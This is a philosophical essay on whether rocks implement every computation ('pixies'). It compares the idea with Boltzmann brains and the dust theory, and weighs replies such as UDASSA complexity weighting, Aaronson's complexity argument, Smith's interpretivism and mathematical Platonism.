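Cosmologists have a similar problem. In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe we observe began as a chance fluctuation from a more disordered state. As *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) recounts, Arthur Eddington pointed out that a fluctuation just large enough to produce one thinking observer is exponentially more likely than one that produces a universe. Such an observer, a brain formed by chance with memories of things that never happened, is called a Boltzmann brain. Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo later argued that some modern cosmological models predict far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers.

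Carroll explains why even the standard model of cosmology might be one of them. If the expansion of the universe continues to accelerate, space will become almost empty but keep a tiny, fixed temperature, and random fluctuations might go on forever. He roughly calculates that about e to the power 10¹²² Boltzmann brains would form in a universe that lasts long enough, but practically none in one that lasts only about as long as ours has so far. He has also argued that empty space may settle into a state in which nothing really fluctuates, though he grants that this is controversial.

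In a universe that fluctuates forever, observation cannot show us that we are not Boltzmann brains. Carroll imagines a scientist who checks that the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang is still there a second later, when a random fluctuation should have vanished. But nearly all the observers in such a universe who seem to remember making this check are fluctuations too. *Realism about the external world* (2026) confirms that the brains typically still outnumber ordinary observers even when only some of the brains are counted.

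Carroll therefore does not claim to have evidence that he is an ordinary observer. He argues that a theory on which we are probably random fluctuations is "cognitively unstable", a phrase he takes from the philosopher David Albert. We would accept such a theory because of what we know about physics. But if it were true, this apparent knowledge would probably have arisen in our heads by random fluctuation, and we would have no reason to trust it. Carroll admits that the theory could still be true. He recommends giving it a credence of zero, or nearly zero, before considering any evidence, because it makes little sense to put much trust in a theory that would leave us no reason to trust anything.

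The argument transfers directly to a computationalist who relies on science. She concludes from what she knows about brains and rocks that she is probably a pixie, which leaves her no reason to think that the world around her rock contains any brains. The argument has less force against someone who accepts computationalism because of thought experiments such as Chalmers's fading qualia. The existence of mappings is a matter of mathematics, and the rest of Putnam's construction requires only that something changes without repeating itself. This second computationalist could therefore think that she is a pixie and keep most of her reasons for thinking so.

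A computationalist who concluded that she was a mind in a rock, or "pixie", would lose some of her reasons for computationalism, because thought experiments about replacing neurons rely on knowledge of neurons that she could no longer trust. She would also have to trust her memory of having followed the argument, and a pixie can seem to remember a proof that it never worked through. She would still be better off in one respect than someone who thinks he is a Boltzmann brain. If computationalism and the mapping premise are true, a pixie that goes through the same states as a careful thinker for ten minutes has thought carefully for ten minutes, and most Boltzmann brains would not last that long.

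Carroll rejects every cosmological model in which Boltzmann brains dominate, rather than only denying that he is one. A computationalist who follows his example should reject the mapping premise, since that is the part of her view that implies that pixies dominate. She can do so and remain a computationalist. Cognitive instability therefore counts against accepting the pixies, but it doesn't support Bishop's conclusion that computationalism is false.

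In the comments on SelfAwarePatterns, Smith rightly said that pixies raise the same doubt as Boltzmann brains, because we can't be certain that we aren't one ourselves. Disagreeable Me replied that he didn't see much of a connection. Later in the discussion, he realised that if every object hosts every mind, nobody has reason to believe that they are real, and he wrote, "I get your Boltzmann connection now".

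Disagreeable Me was right that Boltzmann brains and pixies arise in different ways. A Boltzmann brain is a physical brain, so almost any theory of consciousness implies that it could be conscious, and whether such brains exist depends on the future of the universe. Whether pixies exist depends on what counts as implementing a computation. Cosmologists might rule out Boltzmann brains by showing that the universe will not last long enough to produce them, but this would not rule out pixies. Smith also thought the comparison made pixies a harmless speculation, interesting but impossible to prove or disprove. Carroll's argument suggests the opposite, since he rejects otherwise reasonable cosmological models because of Boltzmann brains.

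### The orderliness of experience

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that theories dominated by Boltzmann brains are cognitively unstable, but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule them out. There is also a Bayesian argument against pixies, which starts from the fact that our experience is orderly. The room I am sitting in looks much as it did a second ago, and dropped cups fall.

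The novelist Greg Egan has made this point about an idea in his *Permutation City* (1994). In the novel, Paul Durham runs a simulated copy of himself and has the computer work through the copy's states out of order, but the copy notices nothing. Durham concludes that states scattered through space and time like dust would be enough for a mind, without any computer to link them. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, Egan concedes that Durham's experiments prove nothing, because the copy's final state would be the same however the computer got there. He also writes that Moravec's essay on simulation contains essentially the same idea.

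Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, though he knows of no convincing purely logical refutation. Some readers have told him that a mind's states must cause one another, but he replies that, according to the theory, causation is just correlation between states. His own objection is that our universe is "far too orderly". If every arrangement of the dust that contained observers were real, those with observers surrounded by chaos would vastly outnumber those with uniform laws. Geoff Smith (2000), in the mailing-list post *Re: Permutation City*, had already offered much the same argument as a "very simple" disproof from probability.

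A robot whose camera has 100 pixels, each black or white, shows how quickly order would disappear. The camera could deliver any of 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, at the next tick of the robot's clock. Only about 8 × 10⁷ of these differ from the present picture in five pixels or fewer. A mapping can supply any input, so a rock hosts a pixie for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ continuations. If we count them equally, about 6 in 10²³ of these pixies see anything like the same scene one tick later, and the rest see noise.

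If we might be pixies ourselves, the orderliness of our experience is therefore evidence against the existence of pixies. The earlier calculation, in which our reactions gave a likelihood ratio of 1, assumed that the people reacting were not pixies. Without that assumption, a single tick of steady vision for the robot is more than 10²² times as likely if pixies don't exist as if they do. The woman in the earlier example needed a ratio of only about 24 to stop believing in them.

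In the LessWrong post *getting over dust theory*, a reader of the novel suggests that this evidence may come from a selection effect, because only minds that remember an orderly world would ask about the dust theory. This would explain why anyone who asks remembers an orderly past. It doesn't explain why the order continues while they think about the question, since a mind could start to ask and then see its surroundings dissolve.

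A defender does better to follow Neal and compare herself only with observers who have exactly her evidence. All of them have orderly experiences and memories, so the order she has seen so far no longer counts against pixies. But in nearly all the pixies that share her evidence, order is about to end. She should therefore expect, every second, that her next experience will be noise. If she points out that the noise has never come, she is relying on her memory, which, by the same reasoning, she has no grounds to trust.

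She could also favour theories in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Every rock contains orderly pixies as well as chaotic ones, so a world with pixies has far more orderly observers than a world without them, and this would more than cancel the evidence from order. Carroll rejects this rule, which philosophers call the self-indication assumption, because of an objection by Nick Bostrom. Suppose two cosmological theories fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who followed the rule could conclude that this theory was almost certainly true without any experiment to test it. With pixies the rule would be even less sensible, since it would favour any theory that put minds in everything, however poor the reasons for it.

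### Refusing to count

All these arguments depend on proportions, which a believer in pixies may deny exist. There is no largest automaton and no limit to how finely a mapping can divide time, so there may be infinitely many pixies of every kind. Proportions in an infinite collection depend on the order in which we list its members. Half of the whole numbers are even if we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but two thirds are even if we list them as 2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3 and so on, taking two even numbers for each odd one, although both lists contain every whole number.

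This is a fair objection to any exact figure. However, if we limit the number of states and steps, the number of pixies is finite, and ordinary observers are a tiny minority. Raising the limit only makes the minority smaller. To get a different answer, the defender has to list the mappings in some other order, perhaps with the simplest first, and explain why that order is right. Refusing to count also gives her no reason to think that she is an ordinary observer, because then neither possibility has a probability.

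She might instead say that she knows she is not a pixie because she can see her hands. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics in this way, and many philosophers think that merely imagining a deception cannot take such knowledge away. But a believer in pixies asserts that rocks actually contain countless minds that seem to see exactly the same hands and would all give the same answer.

### What a pixie's beliefs are about

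The most promising reply is that we probably are minds in rocks, but that this would not make us badly mistaken. Chalmers (2003) defends a similar view in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*. He argues that people who have spent their whole lives in a computer simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*, have mostly true beliefs about the world, although we usually suppose that almost all of those beliefs are false.

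Chalmers begins with the possibility that physics rests on a deeper level of computation, much as chemistry rests on physics. If scientists discovered this, they would conclude that tables were ultimately made of bits, not that there were no tables. He then argues that it doesn't matter what carries out the computation, or whether somebody built it as a simulation. A woman who has always lived in a simulation is therefore in a world where tables are made of bits. Her word "table" refers to those tables, and she is right when she thinks she is sitting at one.

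If the same is true of pixies, the argument fails at premise 5. I may be a pixie, but the brains I have read about belong to *my* world, and neuroscience describes them correctly. I would not know about the rock underneath, just as I might not know what underlies quarks, but my reasons for believing in computationalism would still hold. Disagreeable Me describes a similar picture, in which our universe is a "ghost computation" and the real physical world might be only a single quantity that increases forever.

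Hanley (2016) argues that Chalmers's view does not answer scepticism even about simulations, because of how words for kinds of thing work in natural language. Even if Chalmers is right about simulations, pixies have trouble meeting two conditions he sets. The computation must include elements that correspond to the particles of the simulated world, and the parts that simulate an object must cause our experiences of it in the right way.

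Bishop's pixie fails the first condition. A rock that hosts the robot's experience of red goes through the robot's states, but the mapping supplies the input, and nothing in the rock corresponds to a red square. Chalmers discusses a somewhat similar case, the Chaos Hypothesis, in which my experiences have no source and form regular patterns only by a huge coincidence. Of the cases he considers, he regards this as the only clear one in which nearly everything we believe about the external world would be false.

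The defender can answer that a rock which hosts every computation also hosts simulations of whole worlds with people in them. The beliefs of these pixies can be about their simulated surroundings. But for every simulated world that stays orderly, there are again vastly more computations that match it up to the present and then fall apart, or that began a minute ago with false memories. Chalmers considers a person who has just been created inside a new simulation, memories included, and concludes that her beliefs about the present would be mostly true and her beliefs about the past mostly false. A pixie that lasted only a minute could at best be in that person's position, and would have no evidence from any experiment before that minute.

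The second condition is even harder to meet. Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, considers a world containing several simulations, where several different properties behave as mass does in physics. He says that my word "mass" refers to the one that plays this role *for me*, by causing my experiences of weight and governing the objects I observe. No causal connection can settle the matter in a rock, because the mapping assigns both the table and my experience of the table to the same total state of the rock. A second mapping assigns the same experience to that state but puts a hologram where the table was, and a third puts nothing there. If every mapping counts, nothing makes it true that I am sitting at a table rather than looking at a hologram. The defender needs a reason to prefer some mappings to others before she can say that one of these worlds is mine, but she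 accepted the pixies because she thought there was no such reason.

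## Giving less weight to minds that need complicated mappings

A believer in pixies who needs a reason to prefer some mappings over others can stop counting all mappings equally. Every pixie still exists, but a mind counts for less if finding it takes a more complicated mapping. If the shortest description of the mapping is K bits long, the mind's weight is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves it. The believer hopes that pixies will then have so little weight that she is almost certainly not one of them. The weights would work like the squared amplitudes that weight the branches of a wavefunction.

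### Measuring the length of a mapping

A mapping is usually described by a program for a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The program takes a record of the object's physical states and outputs the states of the computation. The length of the shortest such program is the mapping's Kolmogorov complexity. For a computer, the program can be short, because one rule, such as "above 2.5 volts is 1, below is 0", applies to every memory cell at every moment. For a rock, the program may have to list the computational state assigned to each physical state one by one.

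The formula 2⁻ᴷ is the probability of producing a particular K-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit, on a machine that stops reading once it has a complete program. If the only complete programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, their probabilities would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. The total can never exceed 1, even with infinitely many programs. The defender can therefore assign definite proportions within an infinite collection of pixies, which she couldn't do when she counted them equally.

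A finite total weight can't be divided equally among infinitely many mappings, so any such weighting has to favour some of them and give nearly all the rest very little. Many other formulas would meet this requirement, so it doesn't show that the favoured mappings should be the simple ones, or that each extra bit should halve a mapping's weight.

The weights also depend on the language. If one machine can run another's programs after reading a translator of c bits, no description needs to be more than c bits longer on the first machine than on the second. The translator's length is the same for every mapping, but it can be as large as we like. We could even design a machine that produces the rock's whole list of labels whenever its program starts with a 1. *Re: implementations*, a post from an early mailing-list debate, calls this dependence on language "probably fatal" to a proposal by Mallah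 that required a uniquely simplest mapping. The problem is less serious when descriptions differ greatly in length. If translators between ordinary programming languages take up to 100,000 bits, a change of language can't make up for a description that is 20 million bits longer, but it can easily reverse the order of two mappings whose descriptions differ by 50 bits.

There is also no general method for finding the shortest description. A shorter program that is still running might eventually produce the right output or might run forever, and no procedure can always tell which. We can find an upper limit for K by writing a program that works, but we usually can't prove it is the shortest.

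### UDASSA

People usually call this kind of weighting UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, the computer engineer Wei Dai first proposed it on the everything-list, a mailing list about theories on which everything possible exists, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. The programmer Hal Finney explained it briefly in a post to the same list, *UD + ASSA* (2005), and later in *Summary of UDASSA*.

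The problem about rocks was part of the motivation for this approach from early on. *Computability of consciousness*, a 1999 mailing-list post signed "Hal" and presumably by Finney, says that we must stop treating all computational descriptions of a system as equally valid, and that Kolmogorov complexity "provides a way out". Hal expected some fuzziness to remain about which minds exist, and thought Dai's version dealt with it by using probabilities.

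The universal distribution gives every pattern of information a "measure", the probability that a universal Turing machine running a random program will output the pattern. This is roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is now the length of the shortest program that outputs the pattern. The self-selection assumption is the random-observer principle applied to moments of experience instead of whole observers. Finney connects this assumption to the universal distribution with the principle "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." He admits that this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3, and proposes comparing only objects similar to you in nature and complexity.

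A tiny program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever shows why the measure has to account for the information needed to find a mind. Any pattern can be written as a number, so the program will eventually output one that encodes my present experience. If I received the full measure of that program, I should conclude that I am probably part of a list of numbers. But picking out the right number takes about as many bits as writing out my experience. Finney suspects that most of our measure comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe like ours and another that picks out the observer. Both parts can be short compared with a program that contains a full description of the observer. In a 2004 post, Finney credits Dai with the underlying idea, that an implementation has more measure if a shorter program can locate it in the universe, but adds that Dai doesn't necessarily advocate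 it.

In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), Finney pointed out that the distribution gives a probability of zero to anything no computer could produce, so we shouldn't build a theory of everything on it unless we are certain such things can't exist. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), Dai worried that an AI built to reason this way could never accept evidence of something uncomputable. He called the theory flawed but a useful "stepping stone", and later gave it up for a theory about how to make decisions.

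### Counting the bits

Suppose that a computer runs a robot's mind for a million steps, and that the voltage code for reading the computer takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that each state of the mind has a 20-bit name, which is enough to distinguish about a million states. A table that labels a million successive states of a rock then takes 1,000,000 × 20 = 20,000,000 bits. The weight of the pixie in the rock is therefore the weight of the robot's mind halved 19,999,000 times. A real mind would need far more states, which would make the difference even larger.

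The large number of rocks barely changes this. If there are 10⁵⁰ combinations of a rock and a stretch of time, which is about 2¹⁶⁶, together they cancel only 166 of the 19,999,000 halvings.

Each rock also hosts many pixies, which might have a large total weight even if each has very little. Suppose the robot receives one bit of input at each of its million steps. There are then at most 2^1,000,000 possible runs. If each run has a separate table, adding up their weights cancels at most a million of the halvings, leaving nearly 19 million. If pixies needed tables like these, their total weight would therefore be negligible.

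### A program in place of the table

But a mapping can be an instruction instead of a table: run this mind's program for t steps, and label the rock's t-th state with the result. The rock then serves only as a clock. Suppose the robot's program and a rule that generates its input take 5,000 bits together, and using the rock as a clock takes another 100. The mapping is now 5,100 bits long instead of 20 million. The pixie's weight is still that of the mind in the computer halved 4,100 times, so 10⁵⁰ rocks are not enough to make up the difference, but only because the mind's program is longer than the voltage code.

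If 500 bits of program were enough for some simple mind, the rock would need a mapping of only 600 bits. The same mapping would work on a computer running that mind, since a computer also passes through a series of states and can serve as a clock. The rock and the computer would then have the same shortest mapping, so building the computer would give the mind no more weight than it already had in the rock.

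A short program can have a very complicated output, so a human mind may not need a much longer program. Finney's two-part programs rely on this, because a few simple laws might generate a whole universe with brains in it. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to generate such a universe and pick out one person. If it took 1,050 bits, the mapping for a rock, including the clock, would take 1,150. Each pixie would then have 1/2¹⁵⁰ of the weight of a person whose brain's own mapping takes 1,000 bits, but 2¹⁶⁶ pixies would together have 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times that person's weight. These figures are guesses, and a different reference language could change any of the bit counts by more than they differ from each other.

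Finney's own way of counting avoids this result because it counts the whole program, including the part that generates the universe. A program that outputs my experience has to generate the universe and pick me out. A program that finds the same experience in a rock has to do both, then also locate the rock and use it as a clock. If locating the rock takes 166 bits and using it as a clock takes 100, each rock adds 2⁻²⁶⁶ of my original weight, and 2¹⁶⁶ rocks together add only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The minds in rocks get little weight because of these extra bits. The complexity of a table doesn't matter, since the program has already produced the mind before it gets to the rock.

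Another possible repair is to count the time a mapping takes to run. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds to a program's length the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. This would help if the mapping had to simulate a universe, because a simulation of 10¹²⁰ steps would add about 400 bits, enough to give the pixies in the example about Finney's programs little weight again. But running the robot's program for a million steps would add only about 20 bits. Counting time also doesn't address what seems wrong with the mapping, which is that it carries out the computation credited to the rock.

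### Aaronson's waterfall

Aaronson makes this complaint precise in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), using a waterfall as his example. As with Putnam's rock, we can choose the labels so that if a starting state of the waterfall stands for a chess position, the final state it leads to stands for a good move.

Aaronson asks how anyone could use the waterfall to play chess. The player would have to convert the position on the board into a starting state, let the water fall, and convert the final state into a good move. He conjectures that any chess program that uses the waterfall could be replaced by an equally good one that doesn't and needs about as much time and memory. If so, the conversion does all the computation needed to play chess, whoever is looking at the waterfall. Aaronson doesn't prove the conjecture, and says we couldn't be certain of it without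 knowing in detail how waterfalls behave.

Someone might object that he assumes a convenient way of writing down the waterfall's states, and that a different way would make the conversion easy. He replies that every computational problem involves such a choice. Finding a large number's prime factors would be trivial if we wrote every number as a list of them, but then we would have to find the factors to write the number down.

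Complexity theorists, who study the resources that computations need, had to solve the same difficulty. They compare problems using reductions, procedures that solve one problem with the help of a solution to another. To find the hardest problems that a computer can solve efficiently, they allow only weak reductions, such as those whose working memory grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size. If a reduction could use any efficient procedure, it could solve the original problem by itself and ignore the help, so every efficiently solvable problem would count as the hardest. Aaronson concludes that calling a chess computation equivalent to a waterfall is empty unless we can show the equivalence by a method too weak to solve either problem alone.

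*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* applies the same idea to a list of whole numbers. By the reasoning about Putnam's rock, the list 1, 2, 3 and so on implements every Turing machine, because we can match each step of the machine to its number. The post gives this example after discussing Paul Almond's suggestion, which the essayist Brian Tomasik doubts, that even a single electron could count as running any computation. Matching numbers to steps only lists the steps, but some mappings are simple compared with the machine they describe, and those can show that an object really is computing.

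The voltage code is a mapping of this kind. To find out what state a computer is in after a trillion steps, we measure its voltages, which takes no more effort than after one step. To find the pixie's corresponding state using the short mapping, we have to run the mapping's program for a trillion steps. A limit on effort therefore excludes this program, which weighting by length doesn't. The limit doesn't exclude the table, because looking up an entry is quick, but the table is so long that weighting by length makes its weight negligible. A computationalist who wants to give little weight to both mappings would have to count both length and effort.

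Bishop could still reply that nobody has to use the rock or work out the mapping, since his argument requires only that the mapping exist. Aaronson's argument supports the view that the rock does none of the computing, but a computationalist has to add that experience occurs only where the computing is done. Aaronson doesn't go that far. Elsewhere in the paper he discusses a giant table that could hold a conversation by looking up its replies, and he is reluctant to conclude that efficiency determines what is conscious.

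### What a weight would measure

UDASSA treats a mind's weight as the chance of being that mind. Suppose two people have exactly the same experiences in identical closed rooms, one at the top of the world's highest mountain and the other at a spot in a desert that takes ten more bits to describe. According to UDASSA, each should think she is 1,024 times as likely to be on the mountain as in the desert. Across many such pairs, half of the people would be wrong, although each expected only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. A defender can insist that the chances really are unequal, but the only difference she can cite is that one room's location has a shorter description.

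A weight could instead measure how much experience a mind has. A pixie in agony would then feel almost nothing. But it goes through the same states as a robot in agony, so it would firmly believe that its pain was terrible. This closely resembles the case of Joe, whose faded experience Chalmers found implausible. A computationalist who relies on Chalmers's argument can't comfortably accept vast numbers of minds as badly mistaken as Joe would be.

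If a weight measures how much we should care about a mind, the pixie's pain is as bad as anyone's, but we should care about it less. We don't normally think a pain matters less because its owner is hard to find. A sailor lost on an uncharted island suffers as much as someone in the middle of London, and deserves as much sympathy, even if we are less able to help.

### Suffering in every object

Anyone who accepts the pixies nevertheless seems to need some kind of moral weighting. Suppose I am about to step on a dog's tail. If every object hosts every possible mind, the pain I would cause exists in every stone in the street whether or not I step on the tail. If all these minds count equally, avoiding the tail makes almost no difference to how much suffering there is.

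Appealing to a duty to this particular dog, whatever is happening in the stones, does not avoid the problem, because the dog's body is a physical object too. Under some mapping, it contains the same pain even if I leave the tail alone. If we weight all minds equally, we have no reason to say that the dog's real experience is the one we find by reading its nerves in the natural way. A painkiller could not help a dog already in pain either, for the same reason that smashing a rock would not rescue the minds in it. Moravec accepted something like this when he suggested that people who simulate suffering are only looking at it.

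With weights, we can calculate the moral value of a situation as

M = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …,

where V is the value of each experience, negative for pain, and w is its weight. Before I step on the tail, the pain is in the dog's body only under something like a table of 20 million bits. Afterwards, a code of perhaps 1,000 bits finds it in the dog's nerves. The V for this pain is the same in both cases, but its weight has doubled 19,999,000 times. The pixies in the stones are the same either way, so they drop out of the comparison. I can again harm the dog or help it, and I needn't worry about the stones. (This assumes that no short program finds the pain, since such a program would work on the dog's body before I stepped on the tail as well as after.)

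The same arithmetic gives alarming results for ordinary minds. Suppose it takes a mapping of 1,000 bits to interpret a computer as running a copy of a person, but 1,100 bits to interpret the person's brain, because neurons are less uniform than memory chips. The copy would then count 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as much as the person, and curing its headache would be more important than saving everyone on Earth. The person might count more than the copy if the mappings were written in a language with a short word for "neuron".

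Encryption produces a similar result. Some methods let a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. If finding a mind in such a computer required a mapping with an extra 256-bit key, encrypting the mind would divide its moral weight by 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. A torturer could therefore make a victim's pain morally negligible by encrypting her first, even though she would notice no change.

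Very simple computations are also a problem. Any rock implements an automaton that passes from one state to another and stops, if we call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. If this mapping takes 50 bits to specify, the automaton has 2⁹⁵⁰ times the weight of a mind whose mapping takes 1,000. Even the faintest experience in such an automaton would then matter more than all human experience. A computationalist can answer that the automaton has no experience, but the weighting doesn't establish this, so she needs a separate account of which computations are sufficient for a mind.

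She could try to treat people more equally by making the weights fall more slowly, halving them for every 100,000 bits instead of every bit. The copy in the computer would then count less than 0.1 per cent more than the person. A pixie that needed the 20-million-bit table would still be about 200 halvings lighter than the robot, which is enough to offset 10⁵⁰ rocks. But the number of possible runs in one rock came from a million doublings, far more than 200 halvings can offset, so the pixies in a single pebble would together outweigh the robot. The number of possible programs can double with each extra bit, so the weight has to fall about as fast to keep the total finite, and a fall that steep gives the copy much more weight than the person.

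A cut-off would treat people equally without this difficulty. She could give full weight to every mind whose mapping is shorter than, say, 10,000 bits and none to the others. But the mapping that runs the robot's program is only 5,100 bits long, so every rock would again contain the robot's pain at full weight. To exclude that mapping, she would also have to limit how much of the computation a mapping may do.

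## Locating the minds in the interpretation or in mathematics

Aaronson argued that anyone who used a waterfall to play chess would do all the computing while converting its states into moves. Mike Smith suspected much the same of rocks, so he thinks that a rock has no mind until somebody builds the mapping, and that the mind would then belong to the rock and the mapping together. Disagreeable Me also denies that there are minds in rocks, but he thinks all the pixies exist anyway, because minds are mathematical objects and have no location.

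### Smith's view that the mapping does the work

A mapping under which a rock goes through the states of a human mind would be too complex for a person to hold in mind. In the comments on Disagreeable Me's survey, Smith infers that the mapping would need a separate computer. The computer and the rock would together implement the mind, with the computer doing nearly all the computation. He compares crediting the rock alone to accounting fraud in which one part of a business is credited with what the whole business did.

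He also imagines a patient in a vegetative state. Smith could produce a new conscious being with an elaborate enough "interpretation" of the patient's remaining brain activity. But he would really have built an AI, connected it to a damaged brain and pretended that it was the patient. It would be strange to say that the patient had been conscious all along just because someone could have built this machine.

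A reader of Smith's post on SelfAwarePatterns imagined the extreme case of an algorithm that does nothing, which the right mapping could turn into a clock or a word processor. Smith replied that the philosophical argument requires an object with enough changes of state, though he knew of no objective rule for how many are enough. Putnam's construction provides such a rule by requiring a distinct state for each step of the run. But these states only mark which step the run has reached, so Smith's complaint still applies.

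Disagreeable Me objects that a computation should not need an observer. Suppose a computer with no keyboard or screen runs a simulated world with people in it. If computationalism is true and the program is the right kind, those people are conscious even if nobody looks at the machine. But we also need a mapping to describe the computer as running the program, because nothing in physics makes a particular voltage a 1. If somebody has to apply the mapping before there is a mind, the simulated people are not conscious. If it is enough that the mapping is possible, the rock seems to have a mind too.

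He then asks Smith to imagine an engineer who makes the computer slightly harder to read, for example by having a high voltage stand for 1 on every day except Wednesday. Nobody was reading the machine before, so the change shouldn't affect whether it is conscious. The engineer adds more and more exceptions until the mapping is as complicated as the one for a rock. Disagreeable Me asks at what point consciousness disappears. Smith answers that he would rather ask at what point it appears, because the rock has none to begin with.

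But the engineer's changes don't have to lead to a rock. If the code changes on Wednesdays, the circuits must follow the new code, and each part must still respond to the others as the program requires. However many exceptions she adds, she still has a computer, though one with a very obscure code. To end up with a rock, she would have to remove the circuits gradually and let the mapping supply the results they would have produced. At some stage the mapping would then do the computing in place of the circuits, as Smith claims.

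Smith's later answer uses this difference. If a mapping only lets us see what a system is already doing, the mapping only has to be possible, so a computer without a screen can be conscious. If the mapping has to bring in data or logic of its own, it is part of the implementation, which doesn't exist until somebody builds the mapping. He adds that for a rock to run Wordstar, we would have to be able to draw a border around some pattern in it that accepts the same inputs as Wordstar and produces the same outputs.

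Disagreeable Me replied that one of Putnam's mappings could provide such inputs and outputs. It could for one run, by labelling some of the rock's states as keystrokes and others as words on a screen. But a pattern that *accepts* input would also have responded to other keystrokes, and nothing in the rock would have done so. This requirement makes Smith's condition close to Chalmers's. Smith at first thought that objections like Chalmers's failed, but he later reread the literature, admitted his mistake and concluded that the objection about causes supported his own objection.

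This is a reasonable answer to Bishop, but it rejects the mapping premise instead of accepting the pixies. A rock has a potential mind only in the sense that sand does, since manufacturers can turn sand into computer chips.

### Whether the existence of a mind is open to interpretation

Smith doubts that there is an objective line between a mapping and an implementation, even for ordinary computers. In his post on SelfAwarePatterns, he points out that the same program runs as different physical processes on a desktop computer and on a phone, and that we need a mapping to count them as the same. He concedes that every mapping contributes part of the implementation, so he thinks that whether a system is conscious may be subjective.

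Smith thinks we should expect this. Computationalism, as he understands it, says that the mind is what the brain does, meaning its function, and a thing's function is always open to interpretation. Scientists gave up looking for purposes in nature centuries ago because they could never establish them objectively. In the earlier discussion on SelfAwarePatterns, he compares the question to whether Pluto is a planet or whether viruses are alive.

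Bishop agrees with Smith that computation depends on an observer. But he assumes that consciousness does not, so he concludes that consciousness can't be computation. Smith keeps computationalism and gives up that assumption.

Disagreeable Me thinks that this fails in one's own case. Whatever astronomers decide to call Pluto, there is an object there for them to classify. But if it is open to interpretation whether I have a mind, it is open to interpretation whether I have any experience at all, and I seem to know that I do. He was sure, he told Smith, that he did not exist "at a level of 97.5%". His argument on SelfAwarePatterns has three premises:

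1. A conscious mind cannot half-exist.
2. There is a fact about whether a conscious mind, such as mine, exists.
3. There is no fact about whether a given physical object instantiates a given pattern.

He concludes that instantiating a pattern cannot be what makes a conscious mind exist.

Smith objected to the first premise, replying that consciousness does come in degrees. A newborn is less conscious than an older child, and drugs, tiredness and brain damage can reduce an adult's consciousness without ending it. But Disagreeable Me was asking whether a mind exists, not how conscious it is. He compares a round coaster with a set of atoms in the air that someone has picked out because they happen to form a circle. We can doubt whether the atoms really make up a circle without doubting that the shape is a circle. Similarly, we can ask whether a rock really runs the mind of a wide-awake person.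 Smith's examples don't bear on this question, because a drowsy person's experience certainly exists, even if it is dim.

Smith also argued, in the comments on SelfAwarePatterns, that Disagreeable Me counts as conscious because a healthy adult human is everyone's standard example of a conscious being. He suspected that the demand for an absolute fact is left over from belief in souls. His appeal to a standard example explains why we call each other conscious, but a woman alone on an island with a broken leg would be in pain whatever anyone called her.

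Only a mind can interpret anything, so if a mind exists only under an interpretation, the interpreter's mind needs an interpreter too, and so on without end. Smith could stop the regress by saying that a mind exists from its own point of view, and that this is enough. But every pixie would also exist from its own point of view, if it had one. Disagreeable Me adds that we would have to grant the same existence to fictional minds such as Han Solo's.

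If Smith were right, two people could also disagree about whether a simulated person was in agony without either being mistaken. He expects simulated beings to raise hard moral questions, since they might resemble ordinary conscious beings closely enough to leave us unsure. Most of us, though, would think we were unsure about a fact. By making the existence of experience a matter of interpretation, Smith gives up ordinary computationalism, on which running the right computation is enough for real pain. He could avoid this by keeping only his claim that a rock's mapping does the computing, and treating borderline cases as an unsolved problem.

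### Minds as mathematical objects

In *Rescuing Computationalism with Platonism*, published six days after Smith's post, Disagreeable Me (2016) accepts that physical objects don't make minds exist by running computations. He still calls himself a computationalist because he believes a mind is an algorithm. He attributes consciousness to the algorithm itself rather than to anything that runs it.

Disagreeable Me relies on mathematical Platonism, the view that numbers and other mathematical objects exist independently of people and physical things, outside space and time. On this view, 7 was prime before anyone could count, and an algorithm exists whether or not anybody has written it down. Bees build hexagonal cells because hexagons divide a surface efficiently, but they didn't create the hexagonal pattern. He thinks our ancestors' brains came upon the pattern of the mind in the same way,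 through evolution, and made use of it.

An algorithm does nothing definite until it has an input. Disagreeable Me therefore identifies a conscious life with an abstract *run* of an algorithm on a particular input, and counts each possible life story as a separate mathematical object. Moravec also thought of minds as abstract relationships, but Disagreeable Me supports the idea with puzzles about when a physical computation takes place and how many times it occurs.

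The puzzles use Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program by hand. Suppose, as many computationalists say, that following the program creates a second mind, and that the man stops halfway through for the night. If the second mind still exists because his notes record its state, then a program that has been written down but never run seems to contain a suspended mind too. And since any object can represent any text under some code, every rock would contain suspended minds, even if a stricter account of implementation ruled out active ones.

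If the mind instead stops existing overnight, it should also stop existing whenever the man pauses between two steps. But nothing settles whether picking up a pen is a pause or part of the next step. Disagreeable Me concludes that we can't say exactly when the mind exists.

This shows less than he supposes. Most processes, including storms and the firing of neurons, have vague boundaries when we look closely, so the puzzle is just as hard for someone who thinks consciousness is a biological process in the brain. A computationalist can say that the mind has its experiences over the whole run and doesn't notice the breaks, just as pausing a film puts no gap in a character's afternoon. It may still be vague when the experience happens, but it doesn't follow that it is vague whether it happens.

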